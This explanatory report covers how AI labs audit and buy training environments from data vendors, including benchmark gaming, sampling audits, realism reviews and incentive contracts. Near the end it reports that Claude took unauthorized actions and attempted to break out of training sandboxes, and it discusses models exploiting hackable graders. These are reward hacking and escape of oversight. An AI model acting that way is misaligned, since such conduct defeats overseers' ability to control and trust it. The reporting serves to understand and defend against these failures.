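If a lab buys whatever raises a held-out score, a vendor can earn more by making tasks that resemble the test. According to Z Finance, some Chinese data companies have turned this into a business that insiders compare to cram schools for academic olympiads. A company publishes a benchmark on which most well-known models do badly, then sells labs a "sprint pack" of tasks from the same source. Some companies also rework benchmark questions to help labs raise their scores.

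Z Finance mentions several ways the companies can keep the initial scores low, including graders that accept only one of several reasonable solutions, deliberately vague instructions, and long tasks stitched together from unrelated ones. Cai accused American data companies of much the same thing, so the complaint isn't confined to one country, though neither source documents a particular sale. Many data companies publish benchmarks for ordinary reasons, such as showing customers what they can build.

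A few matching tasks can distort an ablation. Suppose 20 of the 200 tasks in a held-out test have close copies in the vendor's batch, and training raises the model's pass rate on those 20 from 40% to 90%. The overall score goes up by five points even if the model hasn't improved at anything else. The lab would then pay for the batch and tell its users that the model had improved.

Keeping the test private protects a lab better than searching each batch for close copies of its test tasks, because a reworked question may share few words with the original. Better still, the lab can write part of the test after the vendor delivers, using requests users have made since then. A private test still leaks a little whenever the lab tells a vendor which batches did well, because the vendor can make more tasks like the successful ones. The lab therefore has to replace its test from time to time, which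 adds to the cost of the ablation.

### Random audits after delivery

Inspection is much cheaper than an ablation, provided the vendor can't predict which tasks the lab will inspect. If a share d of the tasks is defective and the lab inspects n tasks at random, the chance of seeing no defects is about

(1 − d)^n

| Defective share | 10 tasks inspected | 50 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
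| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| 30% | 2.8% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

If 30% of the tasks are defective, a random sample of ten will include none of them only 2.8% of the time. If the lab instead inspects a first batch that the vendor has prepared carefully, as in the padded deliveries Z Finance described, it can miss the defective tasks every time, however large that batch is. The lab has to receive all the tasks before it draws the sample, so that the vendor can't put its best work where the lab will look.

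If n randomly sampled tasks contain no defects, the lab can be about 95% confident that the defective share of the batch is below 3 ÷ n. With 100 clean tasks, that limit is 3%, so a batch of 1,000 could still contain almost 30 defective tasks.

These calculations assume that inspectors recognize every defect in the sample. If they recognize only half, a random sample of ten from the batch with 30% defects will appear clean about 20% of the time.

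Auriel recommends reading rollouts by hand, using a ten-point checklist that takes around 90 minutes for ten rollouts. The reader checks whether the agent earned its score or found a shortcut, whether a person could have succeeded with the same information, and whether the agent lost points because of a fault in the environment. Reading 100 rollouts would take 15 hours and cost $2,250 at the $150 an hour in Foody's illustration, a small fraction of a million-dollar order. The checklist won't catch everything, because a reader may not notice that a grader would reject a solution nobody has tried yet.

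The lab also has to decide what happens when it finds a defect. If it only refuses to pay for the defective tasks in the sample, the vendor still gets paid for the defective tasks outside it. The lab could instead cut payment for the whole batch by the sample's defect rate, but in the earlier example that would only bring the hurried team's pay down to the careful team's $15,000. If the lab deducted one and a half times the price of each defective task, the hurried team would earn $12,500, less than the careful team.

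Vendors could respond by influencing the inspectors. Z Finance relays a report by Silicon Star that some suppliers have privately promised equity or a share of the proceeds to people who can sway a lab's purchases. A lab can reduce this risk by having one group choose vendors, another inspect their work, and software pick the sample to inspect.

### Tasks drawn from real work

Audits can remove defective tasks, but they don't make the remaining ones representative. Tasks are more likely to be representative if they are based on something a user or an employee did. Companies like Cursor can find examples in their own products, while others have to find partners or buy records.

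Code is the easiest case. ChinaTalk reports that vendors spend heavily on private companies' code repositories, which contain real bugs and the engineers' fixes. A vendor can restore the code to its state before a fix and ask an agent to repair the bug. Somebody once needed that work done, but the grader can still be unfair, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed.

Partnerships can show a lab how people work now. According to Huxiu, Anthropic places engineers inside client companies to map how the work is done and install Anthropic's systems. Financial firms are reluctant to open their operations to outsiders, but some agree because they fear a competitor will do so first. Engineers on site can keep observing results, such as whether a budget is better spent, while an environment built from old records does not change. Clients' contracts determine whether the lab may turn any of this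 into training tasks.

Product companies can also refuse to cooperate. Barber and Denain note that Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site. A lab that wants shopping tasks may have to rely on an imitation of Amazon's site made by someone with no access to Amazon's data.

Records from closed companies are easier to get. Huxiu reports that Humanlaya, a Chinese data company, looks for bankrupt firms that had about 100 employees at their peak. The vendor then has to relink the support tickets, internal messages and business records so that an agent can work with them. Records show what employees did but rarely why, so vendors hire experts to supply the reasons and write the grading criteria, which means that some of the environment is still invented even when all the records are genuine.

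Records of how people behave in an app are also for sale. They can fetch 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each (about $140 to $420), according to Huxiu, so 10,000 of them would cost $1.4 million to $4.2 million. One founder of a profitable app asked an acquaintance at DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, for advice on the direction of AI models, and the acquaintance suggested giving up on products and selling the data.

The people in such records seldom had a say in the sale. According to Futurism, Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Forbes that employee privacy remains a key concern as workers come to depend on tools like Slack. Bobby Samuels, head of the data company Protege, warned that poorly anonymized records could expose individuals to the buyer and even appear in a model's output. But thorough anonymization removes names, amounts and client details, and with them some of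 the clutter that made the records worth buying.

Buying through a vendor can hide copyright and privacy problems from the lab. The unnamed purchasing manager quoted by Z Finance said that a lot of data work is at the edge of copyright and privacy law, and that outside vendors are convenient go-betweens. A lab that wants records because they are authentic therefore needs proof of consent as well as origin.

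A vendor can also satisfy a demand for real sources without producing a representative batch. If it has 10,000 email threads, the easiest tasks to build will come from the few hundred that end in a clear, checkable result. Every task would come from a real thread, but the batch would leave out the negotiations and half-resolved complaints that make up most of the archive. To get a representative batch, the lab would have to choose the threads itself, at random, and pay extra for the ones that are hard to grade.

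### Testing realism before acceptance

A lab can make realism a condition of accepting a vendor's tasks by having practitioners try to distinguish them from real requests. Suppose three accountants each read 100 of the vendor's tasks, mixed with 100 real requests that users have agreed to share, and guess which are which. A reviewer who can't tell them apart will get about 100 of the 200 right. Guessing would produce 120 or more correct answers only about three times in a thousand, so a score that high means the reviewer can detect some difference between the purchased tasks and the real requests. At ten minutes per item, the three reviews take 100 hours in total and cost $15,000 at $150 an hour.

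The reviewers' reasons are more useful than their scores. If they recognized the tasks by the tidy spreadsheets, the vendor can fix the spreadsheets, but tasks they recognized because no client would ever request them have to be removed.

The lab should choose the reviewers itself. Huxiu and Z Finance report that some data companies use experts' names to make data look credible, sometimes when an AI wrote it. Vendors can also learn to add typos and office gossip, which may fool reviewers without making the request any more likely to come up in real use. The review also can't show whether the batch has the right proportion of each kind of request.

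To control the proportions, the lab can set a quota for each type of request. Usage data is a flawed yardstick, but it lets the lab do this without giving anyone's messages to a vendor. One way to set the quotas is to give each type of request a weight:

weight = share of requests × failure rate × harm per failure

In the earlier example of scheduling and currency reconciliation, if every failure did the same harm, an order of 1,000 tasks would include about 894 for scheduling and 106 for reconciliation. If failed reconciliations did more harm, the share of reconciliation tasks would grow, so the split depends heavily on an estimate of the harm. Within each type, the vendor will tend to write whatever is easiest.

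These quotas only work if the lab accepts some tasks that its model usually passes. Otherwise a vendor asked for 894 scheduling tasks would have to invent meetings that are unusually hard to schedule. A lab that doesn't want to spend training compute on easy tasks can use them to test whether training on hard ones has made the model less dependable at ordinary work. Accepting easy tasks could let vendors profit by producing trivial ones, so the lab would need to pay less for easy tasks or put them through the same blind review.

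Nobody has documented a lab using this combination. One person described a mixture of difficulties to Barber and Denain, but even its easiest tasks had a pass rate of only 30%.

### Paying for improvement

Labs could pay vendors according to how much their environments improve a model. A contract might offer a base fee of $500,000 for a batch, plus $100,000 for each percentage point that training on the batch adds to the model's score on a held-out test. The vendor would then lose money on defective tasks, and it could decide for itself whether to spend its time on interviews, harder tasks or better graders.

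No lab is publicly known to have paid this way. Mercor works backwards from a leaderboard target, which is a similar idea, but none of the contracts Foody described ties payment to the result.

Noise is one obstacle. With the 500-task test described above, luck alone would typically move the bonus by about $300,000 in either direction. Because the bonus can't fall below zero, a vendor selling a completely useless batch would lose nothing from an unlucky result and would earn an average bonus of about $126,000.

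Vendors dislike this kind of risk, and few startups with 20 employees could plan around it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory includes a correction for risk. When the supplier has only one kind of effort to choose, the best rate of pay is

α = B ÷ (1 + r × c × σ²)

B is what one more unit of effort is worth to the lab, r is the vendor's aversion to risk, c is how quickly the vendor's costs rise with effort, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. If r × c × σ² equals 1, the lab should pay half of what the improvement is worth. If the error's standard deviation then doubles, the variance quadruples and the best rate falls to a fifth of what the improvement is worth. A lab with a noisy test should therefore offer only a small bonus, which won't change the vendor's behavior much.

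Attributing gains to individual vendors is even harder. If two vendors' spreadsheet batches each add four points alone but only four together, the lab could pay both for four points, pay whichever vendor delivered first, or credit each with two. The last option averages each batch's contribution over both possible orders of arrival. With 12 vendors, that method would require results for 4,096 combinations of batches, and no lab could train a model on every one. A vendor's bonus would also depend on decisions it can't control, such as how long the lab trains and what else it trains on.

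Secrecy may be the hardest problem to solve. To check its bonus, a vendor would need test results from a model the lab hasn't released. Labs are secretive even about what they buy. After Meta took over much of Scale AI, several labs mostly stopped buying from Scale so that Meta wouldn't learn which data they wanted most, according to Kourabi and Patel. If the lab calculates the bonus in private, it can save money by understating how much the model improved. An outside auditor could verify the figure, but the lab would have to trust the auditor with its unreleased model.

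A simpler arrangement is for the lab to place larger orders with vendors whose tasks helped produce good results. The lab doesn't have to publish a score or divide the credit exactly. But a vendor has to guess why its order grew, and it will probably look for the answer in the lab's next specification.

### Building in-house

A lab that builds environments in-house saves the vendor's margin, which may be small. In Foody's illustration, an expert's time accounts for $1,500 of a $2,000 task, so the lab would save at most $500 and would have to recruit and manage the experts itself. A bigger advantage may be that the lab's researchers can look at the model's real failures and write tasks that target them.

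A May 2026 essay, *The data industry is still immature*, reports that Chinese labs have found vendors' environments relatively poor and usually prefer to build their own. Their researchers spend a lot of time making environments by hand, and ByteDance and Alibaba have internal teams to help. By November, the labs' approaches were more mixed. Huxiu reports that the makers of the Kimi models rarely buy from outside, while DeepSeek has created a job dedicated to purchasing, and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have all bought more from outside this year.

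One reason for labs to keep buying environments is that some of the work is dull. Kourabi and Patel say labs have outsourced much of the work of copying existing websites because it takes a great deal of routine engineering. Having research scientists build a working clone of a shopping cart would be expensive.

Employees have incentives too. According to an insider quoted by Z Finance, large Chinese internet companies promote researchers who publish papers and design new model architectures, while people who clean and inspect data struggle to show what they achieved. The insider said nobody wanted to lead a serious data effort for language models because the internal reward system had broken down. Holmstrom and Milgrom described the same problem in suppliers, with payments instead of promotions. The insider cited ByteDance's video team as a counterexample and credited its success to senior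 people who worked on the data themselves.

An in-house team may also hire the same kind of contractors as a vendor. A researcher at a neolab told Barber and Denain that it's hard to find people to oversee the work, and that contractors need motivation and checks that they aren't just using language models. Building in-house removes the vendor's reason to deceive the lab, but not the pressure for volume that preceded Anthropic's month-long freeze. The lab still has to reward careful work and leave time for it.

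### Did Anthropic stop buying?

According to a second-hand claim from August 2026, Anthropic paused purchases from vendors and enlarged its data-quality team. If true, this would be a rare case of a large buyer changing its behavior because of bad environments. Anthropic's August 31 post doesn't confirm the claim.

The post does describe another pause, in which Anthropic stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect attempts to break out of them. Most of this training has resumed, but some environments remain on hold until a person reviews them. The company told Axios that it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

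Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers, but to security, reliability and privacy rather than data quality. The post mentions teams responsible for environment quality but doesn't say they grew, and it doesn't discuss purchases. The claim could still be true, since companies don't normally announce they have stopped ordering something. It could also be a garbled version of the training pause.

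Later statements show that Anthropic still sees its environments as a problem. In its assessment of the security incidents, Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix and remove environments that encourage misaligned behavior. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that in October the company cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations of its agents and again linked their behavior to flaws in training environments. Neither statement settles whether Anthropic stopped buying.

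Huxiu reports more clearly that another buyer, Meta, suspended its work with Mercor, which had suffered a four-terabyte data leak and faced a class action. That dispute was about security, so other vendors can learn little from it about the quality of their own tasks.

Even a confirmed pause would be a blunt remedy, because careful vendors would lose orders along with careless ones, and small vendors might not survive the wait. The pause would improve incentives only if the lab used the time to write better acceptance criteria and told vendors what had changed.

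### A policy for 1,000 tasks

A lab would need to combine several checks, because no single one deals with all of broken graders, contrived tasks and wrong proportions. In a hypothetical example, a lab orders 1,000 accounting tasks at $1,000 each and uses its usage data to set a quota for each type of request. It asks for 700 tasks that the current model passes 2 to 70% of the time and 300 that it passes 70 to 95%.

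| Check | What the lab does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Runs a reference solution, an empty solution and 16 model rollouts on every task, and searches for copies of benchmark tasks | $120,000 |
| Audit | Reads two rollouts for each of 100 tasks, chosen at random after delivery | $4,500 |
| Blind solves | Has accountants complete 30 of those 100 tasks without seeing the answers | $36,000 |
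| Realism review | Has three accountants compare the 100 tasks with 100 real requests | $15,000 |
| Ablation | Runs three pairs of training runs on a smaller model, for one batch in four | $72,000 on average |

The total is $247,500, or about a quarter of the price of the tasks. The computing costs use Erdil and colleagues' prices and assume that the smaller model costs a tenth as much to run. The lab randomly chooses which batches to ablate and doesn't tell the vendor. It uses the result to decide future orders and doesn't blacklist a vendor for a single bad score.

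The vendor replaces any task that fails the automatic tests. The lab then returns the whole batch if the audit and blind solves reveal more than four defective tasks in the sample of 100. If 2% of the tasks have defects that the inspectors would recognize, the batch has about a 96% chance of passing. At 5% the chance is about 43%, and at 10% it is about 2%.

Suppose the vendor delivers a batch with the following faults.

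| Fault | Tasks affected | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The software crashes, or an empty solution passes | 60 | The automatic tests find all of them |
| The grader rejects some correct solutions | 90 | About nine are in the sample. If inspectors recognize six, the lab returns the batch |
| The task copies one from a benchmark | 40 | The search finds close copies but misses reworded ones |
| No client would ask for the work | 150 | About 15 are in the sample, and the accountants point out many of them |
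| An unusual trick fools the grader | 10 | There is a 35% chance that none is in the sample, and inspectors may miss any that are |

When the lab returns the batch, it has identified only six of the 90 overly strict graders. To find the others, the vendor has to inspect the 900 tasks outside the sample. At the lab's pace of 18 minutes per task, that takes 270 hours and costs $40,500. A vendor that expects to pay this has a reason to inspect its tasks before delivery, when its writers still remember how each one works.

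The ten tasks with hackable graders would probably pass inspection. Since the model may find a trick during training that inspectors missed, the lab would have to keep reading a random sample of rollouts during the run and remove any task whose score rises because the model is exploiting the grader. The lab could also charge the vendor for those tasks, if the contract allows this months after delivery.

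The policy can't correct a mistake in the order. If accountants mostly need help chasing clients for missing receipts, but rarely ask the current model for it because the model does it badly, the usage data will show little demand and the quota will be small. A vendor could then meet every requirement and still deliver almost no tasks about receipts.
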